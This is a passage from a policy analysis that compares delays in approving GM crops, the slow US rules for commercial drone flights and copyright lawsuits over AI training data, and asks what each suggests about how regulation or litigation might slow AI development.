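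Two surveys paid for by CropLife International, the trade association of the large seed and pesticide companies, give higher figures. The consultancy Phillips McDougall carried out the first in 2011, and AgbioInvestor carried out the second in 2022. AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) summarises the second. Each survey asked the largest developers about a trait approved for growing in two countries and for import in at least five.

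| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six | Four |
| Total cost of a new trait | $136 million | $115 million |
| Approval | $35 million (26%) | About $43 million (38%) |
| Research, breeding and other work | $101 million | About $72 million |
| Time from discovery to sale | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

The companies had an interest in reporting high figures, and outsiders can't check them. But even on the industry's own numbers, the cost of approval rose by only about $8 million, roughly in line with inflation. Its share of the total rose mostly because the rest of the work became cheaper. The extra 3.4 years is a more significant change than the added cost.

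In the 2022 survey, the regulatory phase took 51 per cent of the time, or more than eight years. Regulation may delay a trait by less than that, because some of the work can overlap. In the 2011 survey the separate stages add up to more than 22 years, but the whole process took 13, so companies must have carried out many of them at the same time. A better estimate of the delay comes from a representative of the seed company DuPont Pioneer, who told the National Academies that a GM variety takes 13 years to reach the market and a conventional hybrid takes seven, and blamed the regulatory requirements. Some of those six extra years presumably went on finding and testing the gene, so regulation probably accounts for less than six.

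Regulators have also been slow to decide. The US Department of Agriculture finished 30 full reviews between 2015 and 2025 and missed its own deadline every time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations*. Only eight took less than 360 days, twice the official limit.

For society as a whole, delays in approving GM crops reduce the benefits far more than the expense of testing does. Phillips and Williams describe a study by Bayer, Norton and Falck-Zepeda of four GM crops in the Philippines. Making approval four times as expensive cut each crop's expected net benefit by 1 to 7 per cent. A one-year delay cut it by 12 per cent (for an insect-resistant rice) to 36 per cent (for a virus-resistant tomato), and a three-year delay cut the tomato's by 93 per cent. Most of the loss from delay falls on farmers and consumers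 rather than on companies.

### Europe after 1998

The European Union (EU) approved several GM crops in the 1990s but none between October 1998 and May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweet maize. National governments vote on each application, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. No law banned the crops, and officials kept accepting applications.

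The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approval decisions, and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not consider whether GM food was safe. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, but the ruling had almost no effect on planting. One insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998, is still the only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially. They planted about 112,000 hectares of it in 2019, nearly all in Spain and the rest in Portugal. In 2015 the EU formally allowed member governments to forbid cultivation on grounds other than safety, and more than half of them did.

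Europe's restrictions on growing GM crops moved production abroad far more than they reduced its use of them. European livestock eat large amounts of soya from the United States, Brazil and Argentina, almost all of it GM. The National Academies cite a European Commission model in which losing all three suppliers at once would raise the price of soya by more than 200 per cent. Refusing to grow GM soya cost Europe much less than refusing to buy it would have. Labelling rules had a stronger effect in supermarkets, because most food manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label.

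Research also declined. Applications to run GM field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. Trials were still legal, since the halt applied to commercial approvals, but companies had little reason to test crops they couldn't expect to sell. BASF, a German chemical company, waited 13 years before its potato that makes starch for industry was approved in 2010. In January 2012 it stopped selling the potato, announced that it would develop no more crops solely for European farmers, and moved the headquarters of its plant science division from Germany to North Carolina. It cited a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe.

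BASF cut about 140 jobs in Europe but kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent. It already had a research site in North Carolina, and its main customers were in the Americas. The approval delays were one reason for the move, but faster approvals would not have created demand for the potato.

The EU is now easing the rules for some plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the GM rules also cover gene-edited plants. Gene editing usually changes a plant's own DNA without adding a foreign gene. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law on such "new genomic techniques" (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials confirm that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes stay under the old rules, as do all edited plants that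 tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide. The law applies two years after it enters into force, so not before July 2028, about ten years after the court ruling.

### Golden Rice

Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the first version of Golden Rice in 2000. Genes from a daffodil and a bacterium made its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Potrykus blamed regulation for delaying the project by more than ten years.

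The Philippines was the first country to approve the rice for planting, in July 2021. Soon after farmers began growing it, opponents including Greenpeace and a farmers' group asked the courts to intervene. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for a GM aubergine, because it considered the evidence of safety insufficient.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, made the best-known estimate of the harm from delay, using India as the case. Approving a new crop is hard to reverse, so a government may reasonably wait for more information if it thinks the possible costs are large. They calculated that India would have to perceive those costs as about $199 million a year for the delay to make sense. They also estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade.

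The weakest point of their estimate is its assumption that the rice was available from early 2000. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and Syngenta, a Swiss seed company, did not produce a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that the version in its field trials yielded less than local varieties, and its breeders then switched to a different genetic insertion. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, argued in 2016 that these breeding problems explained the delay better than activists did, even though protesters had destroyed a trial plot in 2013.

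Wesseler and Zilberman inferred the $199 million figure from the length of the delay, so anything else that slowed the rice makes its opponents look more powerful. The estimate of lives lost depends on how many families would have eaten the rice, and capsules and fortified food can also supply vitamin A.

The final review of Golden Rice in the Philippines took about four years, from an application in 2017 to the permit in 2021, which is about a fifth of the 21 years between the first publication and the permit. Rules on field trials probably slowed the breeding too, but it is very hard to say by how much. If the rice had been ready by about 2010, the harm from regulation was still very large, though well below the 2014 estimate.

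Some opponents objected to more than the safety evidence. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy's *Missing the story on golden rice* argues that the dispute is about who controls what farmers grow and what people eat. This objection applies less to Golden Rice than to most GM crops, because its licence lets poor farmers save and replant the seed without paying royalties.

### Where the crops spread anyway

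American farmers adopted GM seed quickly. Herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 17 per cent of US soya land in 1997 and 68 per cent in 2001. GM varieties now cover more than 90 per cent of US land under soya, maize and cotton. US approval was expensive, but a company could spread the cost over tens of millions of hectares. Even so, the number of approved field tests, one measure of research activity, peaked in 2002 (USDA Economic Research Service, 2014), although companies kept developing new varieties.

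Farmers in other countries sometimes planted GM crops before they were approved. In 2001 Indian officials found thousands of hectares of unapproved insect-resistant cotton in Gujarat. A local company had sold the seed as an ordinary hybrid. The government ordered farmers to destroy the crop, they protested, and regulators approved Monsanto's version a few months later. Brazilian farmers smuggled herbicide-tolerant soya from Argentina until their government legalised it. India later suspended a GM aubergine that its regulators had cleared, and in 2019 officials found GM aubergine growing illegally.

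This leakage reduces the harm from a delay. Phillips and Williams cite an estimate that a two-year wait for approval cost Indian cotton farmers more than $100 million. Farmers already growing unapproved seed still got the benefit, so the true loss was smaller. Seed is easy to smuggle because a farmer can multiply it and an inspector can't tell it from ordinary seed by looking. The regulator also loses control of smuggled seed. Nobody had checked the illegal varieties, and the companies that held the patents earned nothing from them.

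### Small crops, small developers and large firms

A rough calculation shows which crops approval costs rule out. Suppose a company spends $F$ on approval, earns $m$ per hectare each year and wants its money back in $n$ years. Ignoring interest, it needs to sell seed for an area of

$$A = \frac{F}{m\,n}$$

Phillips and Williams assume that a company recovers $10 per hectare each year for ten years. To recover a $500,000 approval cost in a small country, it would then need 5,000 hectares planted every year. To recover the $35 million in the 2011 survey, it would need 351,000. American law counts a crop as minor if it covers less than about 121,000 hectares, and only about 30 of the country's more than 600 crops reach that area. Using the same method, Phillips and Williams find at least 40 maize-growing countries where a company probably couldn't recover even the lowest likely approval cost.

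Developers of high-value crops can charge more than $10 a hectare, and some have won approval. Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a company of eight people, did so in the United States and Canada for an apple that doesn't turn brown. It estimated its out-of-pocket regulatory costs at only about $50,000, but it spent five to six years gathering field data and another five waiting for the American decision. Paying staff during that time with nothing to sell brought the total to about $5 million. The company avoided the cost of foreign approvals by not exporting.

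Public researchers have found it harder to get GM crops approved. In 2015 a virus-resistant papaya was the only GM crop from the public sector that American farmers were growing. Its developers at Cornell and the University of Hawaii took 12 years to get it approved in Japan, partly because they lacked the time and money to work on the application full time. Meanwhile Hawaii's share of Japan's papaya imports fell from 97 per cent to less than 15. Public projects can be cheap if they stay in one country and reuse existing test data. ISAAA's *Cost of Developing a GM Crop Demystified* (2016) reports estimates of $1.3 million to $1.5 million to bring a disease-resistant potato to poor farmers in one developing country.

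High approval costs therefore favoured large firms, although it is less clear how much they helped firms become large. The four largest seed companies' share of the world market rose from 21 per cent in 1994 to 54 per cent in 2009. Patents and mergers also contributed to this concentration, and the National Academies consider it unsettled whether GM crops sped it up. All six firms in the 2011 survey were multinationals, and four remained by 2022 because Dow had merged with DuPont and Bayer had bought Monsanto.

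Phillips and Williams think companies treat skill at getting approval as a competitive advantage and guard what they know about it. A large company can dislike the cost of regulation and still benefit from its effect on competitors.

### What this suggests about AI

AI licensing that cost this much would probably affect the same kinds of developer. Approval takes up more than a third of the cost of a new crop trait, but frontier models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. A $40 million approval would therefore add little to a leading developer's costs, but it would shut out most universities and start-ups. Frontier development would slow less than research on small, specialised models because a few very large companies dominate it.

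Delay would hurt a leading AI developer more than fees would, but the developer could still use an unreleased model in its own research, whereas a seed company earns nothing from a trait until farmers can plant it. AI developers also have no equivalent of the mixed grain shipment. They can release a model in one country and withhold it in another, as some have done in response to EU rules, so a slow regulator abroad has less power over release at home than Japan or Europe had over American maize.

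## Commercial drones: waiting for permission to fly

Companies that wanted to deliver parcels by drone could also choose where to operate, and several American ones flew abroad while they waited for permission at home. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, never banned commercial drones outright, but it required each operator to get specific permission and for years had almost no means of granting it. It now lets nearly everyone make short flights within the pilot's sight, but still approves most longer flights one operator at a time.

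### The American rules since 2007

The policy dates from February 2007, when the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* stated that nobody could fly a drone without specific authority. Public bodies such as the armed forces could apply for a certificate. Hobbyists could rely on guidance from 1981, which asked them to stay below 400 feet and away from crowds. Businesses could not rely on that guidance, although some had been doing so. They needed an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA was issuing only experimental ones, which ruled out paid work such as aerial photography.

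In the same notice, the FAA said it was considering a lighter category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, but it took more than nine years to create one.

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to begin integrating drones into ordinary airspace by the end of fiscal year 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law also allowed the government to exempt individual operators from needing an airworthiness certificate, and in September 2014 the FAA began granting exemptions case by case. In June 2016 it published a general rule, Part 107, for drones under 55 pounds. Pilots have to pass a knowledge test and keep the drone in sight, and they need a waiver to go beyond the rule's limits.

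Paid delivery beyond the operator's sight requires more than a waiver. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Drones* (2023) that a delivery company must obtain an air carrier certificate under rules written for crewed aircraft. Applicants then need exemptions from the rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement to carry flight manuals on board.

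On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108. Congress had wanted it by September 2024. President Trump then ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, and the FAA missed that date too. DroneXL (2026) blames a dispute about right of way. Drones currently have to give way to all other aircraft, but under the proposal some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. It was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

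### Individual permission and general rules

Under a general rule, anyone who meets the regulator's published conditions may fly. Individual permission can require the same precautions, but an official has to read each application first, so the regulator's staffing can limit the size of the industry.

If officials approve $c$ applicants a month, the applicant at position $n$ in the queue waits $n/c$ months for individual permission. If a general rule is $R$ months away, it arrives sooner than individual permission for everyone behind position $cR$. In March 2015 the FAA granted 34 exemptions. At that pace it would have approved only about 700 operators in the 21 months between the first exemptions and the 2016 rule.

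The FAA actually cleared more than 5,500 by that summer because it changed its procedure. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the transport department's watchdog, describes the change. At first, officials took up to 215 days over an application. In 2015 they began using contractors and a template for requests that closely resembled ones they had already granted, and monthly approvals rose to 314 by May. According to Fortune (2015), about a dozen companies had approval at the start of that year and more than 1,000 by August.

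The FAA gained this speed by relying on what applicants wrote, without verifying that they could meet the conditions. By then, exemptions worked almost like a general rule, except that operators still had to file paperwork. The auditors found operators who flew without the required pilot's licence and others who didn't understand that they could not fly at night.

The actual general rule still brought in many more people. By early December 2016, about three months after it took effect, the FAA had processed 22,048 applications for the new pilot certificates. An exemption covered a company and a certificate covers one pilot, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the exemption system had kept many operators out, or that many had been flying illegally.

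Drone flights beyond the operator's sight still needed individual permission. The FAA refused 73 per cent of requests for riskier operations, such as flying over people or beyond sight, according to the inspector general's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018). In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, it received 17,098 waiver requests of all kinds, approving 3,492 and denying 10,712, according to GAO figures reproduced in DroneVideos' *New GAO Report Cites Major Obstacles to FAA Approval of Drone Flights*.

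A refusal did not always mean the proposed flight was dangerous. The inspector general found that the FAA struggled to get enough information from applicants and to explain its refusals to them. More than half of the 15 industry groups GAO interviewed complained that the agency's requirements were unclear.

The number of approvals has risen quickly since then, though the counts disagree. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports an inspector general's figure of 190 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight by October 2024. The main trade association counts 203 in 2024 alone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) puts the total above 1,000 by December 2025, when the FAA expected the commercial fleet to exceed one million drones. Waiver counts understate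 how much long-distance flying the FAA allowed, because one waiver can cover many flights and the FAA also grants other kinds of permission. McNabb gives a total of 26,870 approvals in 2023 across the different kinds.

### Where the delivery companies went

Amazon announced its delivery drones in December 2013. In March 2015 the FAA gave the company an experimental certificate for a model that Amazon had already replaced, and by then Amazon was testing outdoors in British Columbia, Canada. It made its first customer delivery near Cambridge, England, in December 2016. Google had tested its drones in Queensland, Australia, in 2014, and Wing, the company that grew out of that project, opened a commercial service in Canberra in 2019. Zipline, a Californian start-up, began flying blood to clinics in Rwanda on 14 October 2016. Gavi's *Rwanda launches world's first national drone delivery service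 powered by Zipline* (2016) describes it as the first national service of its kind.

| Company | First service abroad | US certificate | First commercial service in the US | Gap between services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Britain, December 2016 (small trial) | August 2020 | California and Texas, December 2022 | Six years |
| Wing | Australia, April 2019 | April 2019 | Virginia, October 2019 | Six months |
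| Zipline | Rwanda, October 2016 | June 2022 | Arkansas, November 2021 (limited) | Five years |

American rules probably caused much less delay than the longest gaps suggest. Wing offers the fairest comparison because it sold much the same service in Australia and the United States, and it launched in the United States only six months after it launched in Australia. Even in Australia, Wing took almost five years to go from its first tests to a commercial service. Some of that time went on Australian approvals, but much of it probably went on making the system work.

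Amazon's six years are the gap between a trial with a handful of customers and a service that households could sign up for. A 2023 FAA letter to Congress dates the start of Amazon's commercial operations to August 2020, when GAO says the company received its certificate, but American households got their first parcels 28 months later. Several of Amazon's test aircraft crashed in 2021. The FAA had also attached conditions to its approval, including limits on flying over people and roads, so the law accounts for some of the 28 months too.

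Zipline had good reasons to start in Rwanda regardless of American rules. The Rwandan government suggested the project in 2015 and opened its airspace, and only a quarter of the country's roads were paved, according to Fortune (2019). MIT Technology Review describes the founders searching the developing world for places where delivery drones could save lives. An American hospital with a good road to the nearest blood bank needed the service less. Zipline also kept designing its aircraft in California, so most of the engineering stayed in the United States when flights moved abroad.

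The time the FAA took to issue certificates is a more direct measure of legal friction. It averaged two and a half years at first and later fell to between six and eight months, according to McNabb. By September 2022 the agency had received 48 applications for delivery certificates and issued four. Companies could keep improving their aircraft while they waited, so the first services were probably delayed by less than the processing time. Together, the dates suggest that American rules delayed the first delivery services by between six months and three years. The delay to large-scale delivery is longer and hasn't ended, because companies still have no general rule to work under.

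The FAA itself now treats the loss of investment as a risk. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) presents the coming rule as a way to keep companies investing in American drones instead of moving their money abroad.

### Did regulation hand the market to DJI?

When the FAA announced the 2025 proposal, the transport secretary promised that America would lead the technology instead of China. Many people in the industry go further and claim that American regulators handed the drone market to DJI, a manufacturer based in Shenzhen. DJI did dominate early, making about 65 per cent of the aircraft named in American exemptions by the beginning of 2016 (General Aviation News, 2016).

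The dates give the claim some support. DJI launched its Phantom, a small, ready-to-fly camera drone, in January 2013. American businesses could not lawfully fly one for pay until late 2014 at the earliest. An American company making drones for farmers or surveyors therefore had few legal customers at home in the years when DJI was growing fastest. When GoPro, a Californian camera maker, left the drone business in 2018, it blamed hostile regulation in Europe and the United States as well as tough competition.

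But the FAA's restrictions applied to operators of every brand of drone, and DJI sold into the same American market as its rivals. The market was large because hobbyists could fly with very few restrictions. The FAA received more than 500,000 registrations from owners of small drones in the first year after it made registration compulsory in December 2015. American manufacturers were free to compete for these buyers but lost. 3D Robotics, a Californian company, launched a rival drone in 2015 but sold far fewer than it had made. It also faced price cuts from DJI, and it stopped producing drones in 2016. GoPro recalled its own drone in 2016, soon after launch, because some lost power in flight.

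DJI's advantages were mostly in manufacturing and design. It built its drones close to its component suppliers in Shenzhen and developed the camera, stabiliser and flight software together. These strengths also mattered to commercial buyers. About 90 per cent of the nearly 3,000 companies with exemptions had fewer than ten employees and less than $1 million in annual revenue, and businesses that small usually want a cheap drone that works straight away.

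France is a useful comparison because it adopted general rules for commercial drones in 2012, four years before the United States. The French manufacturer Parrot still lost ground to DJI and cut about a third of its drone staff in 2017.

American regulation may still have influenced which kind of company succeeded. Because hobby flights were nearly free of rules and paid flights were not, the early money was in consumer camera drones, where low-cost manufacturing mattered most. Earlier rules for commercial flights might have helped American makers of specialised equipment survive, but they are unlikely to have changed who won the mass market.

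### Which parts of the technology waited

Waiting for permission delayed drone delivery and long-distance flight, but mostly did not delay the development of aircraft, sensors and software. In 2007 about 50 American organisations were already developing some 155 designs, many of them for the armed forces. Hobbyists' purchases funded better cameras and batteries, and film-makers and surveyors bought the improved equipment once they had permission to fly.

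The software and sensors that let a drone avoid other aircraft are a harder case, because developers improve them partly by flying beyond the pilot's sight, which the rules restricted. They were also a technical obstacle. In an FAA programme to develop such flights, participants made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight but only 763 without a visual observer, according to McNabb. Paying observers removes much of the commercial advantage. All eight lead participants attributed the reliance on observers to technical problems and the lack of a traffic management system for low-flying drones. They would also have needed permission to fly without observers, so the figures can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the technical problems.

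Most approved operators detect other aircraft by receiving the position signals they broadcast, but gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may not broadcast any. Cameras or radar can help find these aircraft, but the extra equipment can be heavy, and people in the industry told GAO that it was less effective than the signals. If the FAA had issued a general rule in 2020, many operators would still have needed years to meet a sensible safety standard, so part of the wait for the rule probably did not delay them.

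The delivery companies went abroad because they had to fly over real streets and houses to develop their service, whereas an AI developer can do much of the equivalent testing in-house.

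## Copyright suits over training data

Even AI developers that test their models in-house have to train them on other people's writing, pictures or music, which is usually under copyright. Some people who want to slow AI down have proposed that experienced lawyers bring many suits under existing laws, in as many countries as possible, instead of waiting for new AI laws. Copyright in training data is the obvious ground for these suits, but campaigners have also suggested privacy law, employment claims by poorly paid data workers, and laws against practising medicine or law without a licence.

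Advocates of lawsuits mainly argue that companies can lobby to weaken a bill, but once sued they can only settle or try to win. But a case that campaigners lose can set a precedent that protects developers from later claims. A foreign judgment has little force unless the company has assets in that country or a court where it does have assets agrees to enforce it. Suits also tend to follow harm, so they do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory before a model is released.

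Rights holders have sued in large numbers for their own reasons. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) shows 138 US copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026. The same site's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI*, begun in 2024, counted 47 a year earlier. If lawsuits can slow frontier AI, some effect should be visible by now.

### Copying, fair use and remedies

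To train a language model, a developer downloads web pages, books and other files, strips out the formatting and stores the cleaned text. During training, computers load the text in small batches, and the model learns to predict each next word or part of a word. Every download, stored dataset and batch in memory is a copy, and copying copyrighted work requires the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data, although it doesn't store the dataset as a file.

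In the United States the main exception is fair use, which judges decide by weighing four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
- the nature of the original work
- how much of it the defendant took
- the effect on the work's value or market

If a fair use defence fails, the copyright owner can ask for money, an injunction or the destruction of copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of loss. The total therefore depends mostly on how a court counts works. The New York Times accuses OpenAI of copying about six million articles published between 1928 and 2024. The minimum damages would be about $4.5 billion if each article counted as a work, but about $27 million if each daily issue did, since there were roughly 35,000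 issues. In Britain and Germany, owners usually recover something closer to a lost licence fee, so suing in many countries increases the number of cases much more than the total damages.

A copyright owner who wins a case in the United States can ask for an injunction, which orders the defendant to stop. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision, the owner must also show that money would be inadequate and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Judges can also order infringing copies destroyed, and the Times has asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles. Regulators have already forced companies to delete models on other grounds. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures, because it had misled those users.

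### The American rulings

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued in August 2024 over books that Anthropic had obtained in two ways. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and it had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use and that training was "quintessentially transformative" (Winters and Mechling, 2025, *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for 'Fair Use' of Copyrighted Material*). He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even though Anthropic had used some of them for training.

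Alsup then let the authors sue as a class. The class covered about 480,000 books, excluding duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. At $150,000 a book, Anthropic could in theory have owed up to about $72 billion. It settled within weeks for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum. The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) lists instalments that run to September 2027. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

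Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also in California, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. But the authors had offered little evidence of this "market dilution", so Meta won. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to poor lawyering. As precedent, the ruling helps later plaintiffs almost as much as it helps Meta, because they now know what evidence to bring. As of July 2026, a trial on other issues was still to come.

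The only appeal ruling so far went against the company that did the training, Ross Intelligence. Ross built a search engine for lawyers and hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Many of the questions in them came from headnotes, the summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. According to Klehr's *In a First-of-Its-Kind Ruling*, the judge decided the purpose and market factors of fair use for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross.

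A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had used a rival's material to build a substitute for the rival's product. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), she called the use "minimally transformative at best". Ross's system returned passages from court opinions and generated no text of its own, so the decision settles little for chatbots. But it shows that calling a use "training" doesn't protect a developer that sells a direct replacement for what it copied.

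### Training in another country

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain, and British copyright law doesn't cover copying done elsewhere. Its remaining copyright argument was that offering the model in Britain amounted to importing an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about images that carried its watermark, and it got permission to appeal the import ruling.

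A week later a Munich court took a different view, ruling that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics in answer to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models had memorised them. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics and to pay damages, and refused a six-month grace period. OpenAI could still appeal.

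These two decisions matter more for whether developers can avoid copyright law by training abroad than for the sums involved. If a model contains no copies of the works it was trained on, a developer can train it where the law is permissive and then sell it in countries where the same training would be illegal. Japan and Singapore both have broad exceptions for computer analysis of copyrighted works. On the Munich court's view, a country can act against the model itself wherever it was trained, but only over works the model has memorised, which may be few. OpenAI can easily and cheaply block the nine songs in ChatGPT's answers. Removing them from the model's weights is much harder, and a strict reading of the order could require some retraining.

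### The suits against OpenAI and Anthropic

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. By September 2026 the case had merged with a dozen similar ones, and both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* compares the filings. The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says the publishers' experts found 6.3 million in training data. OpenAI's expert found 24 passages copied word for word in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole archives to build a product that answers questions readers used to bring to news sites, and that other AI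 companies already pay for such material. Low rates of word-for-word copying don't rebut the first argument, because a chatbot can replace a news article without quoting it.

In a brief supporting OpenAI, the United States (2026) argued that a mistaken ruling would hold back scientific progress and American prosperity. On 6 November the judge accepted 56 other briefs from outside parties, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). He had not ruled by mid-November. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Axios expects a decision within months and says a trial is possible in 2027.

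Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023, and their motion for judgment concerns the lyrics of 499 songs. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused their early request for an injunction against training on their lyrics, though Anthropic agreed to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing the lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026 Lee seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. On 30 October she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by then.

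On 4 November a judge dismissed a second suit by music publishers, over more than 20,000 songs, but let them amend it (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). They had asked for $3 billion, which equals the $150,000 maximum for each of 20,000 songs.

One dispute in the lyrics case bears directly on delay. Anthropic argues that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text on the public web and that it collected the lyrics only as a by-product, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). The publishers reply that if Anthropic does not particularly need their lyrics, it had no good reason to copy them. Both positions can be true, because a developer could lose almost any single owner's work with no noticeable effect but would struggle without everyone's. At about a thousand tokens (the word fragments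 that models read) each, the 6.3 million news articles come to perhaps six billion tokens. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion, so the articles would have made up about 0.04 per cent.

### Whether any suit has delayed a model

There is no well-known case of a developer delaying, withdrawing or retraining a frontier model because of a copyright suit. Developers would have reasons to keep such a case quiet, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that the suits have had no effect. But developers have kept releasing leading models while the suits continued.

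| Case | Filed | First decision on the main claim | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | May 2020 | February 2025 | Almost five years |
| Getty v. Stability AI | January 2023 | November 2025 | Almost three years |
| Kadrey v. Meta | July 2023 | June 2025 | Two years |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | October 2023 | None by November 2026 | Over three years |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | December 2023 | None by mid-November 2026 | Almost three years |
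| Bartz v. Anthropic | August 2024 | June 2025 | Ten months |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | November 2024 | November 2025 | One year |

GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when the Times sued. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the end of September 2026 it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to a TechSpot headline. An order to destroy GPT-4 would now do OpenAI little harm. The Times would need an order that also covered later models, and would have to show what they were trained on.

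Bartz was the quickest American case and the most expensive, but Anthropic could easily afford the $1.5 billion settlement. It raised $13 billion in the same month, and two months later it committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, twenty times the settlement. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $20 billion by early 2026. At that rate, the settlement was less than a month's sales. It also did not delay Anthropic's next product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company released four days after the court gave preliminary approval.

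The law changed how Anthropic got its books. Evidence in the case showed that staff became less keen on pirated copies for legal reasons, and the company had started buying printed ones before the authors sued. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) similarly argues that the prospect of a long lawsuit over AI harms can influence a company's behaviour, even though most claims settle and judgments can take years or even decades. Buying books cost money but probably didn't slow Anthropic down, since staff could scan them while other work continued.

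Smaller companies have fared worse. Ross shut down in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it and four years before it lost in court. It said the suit had drained its money and scared off investors. The three largest record companies sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups that generate music. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and stopped customers from downloading the songs they made. In its settlement with Warner, Suno agreed to replace its models with new ones trained on licensed music. A suit can therefore force a company to withdraw a model when a few owners control most of the material and the company needs their goodwill. The same pressure hasn't worked on developers of large language models, which train on material from millions of owners and have far more money.

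### The argument that courts are too slow

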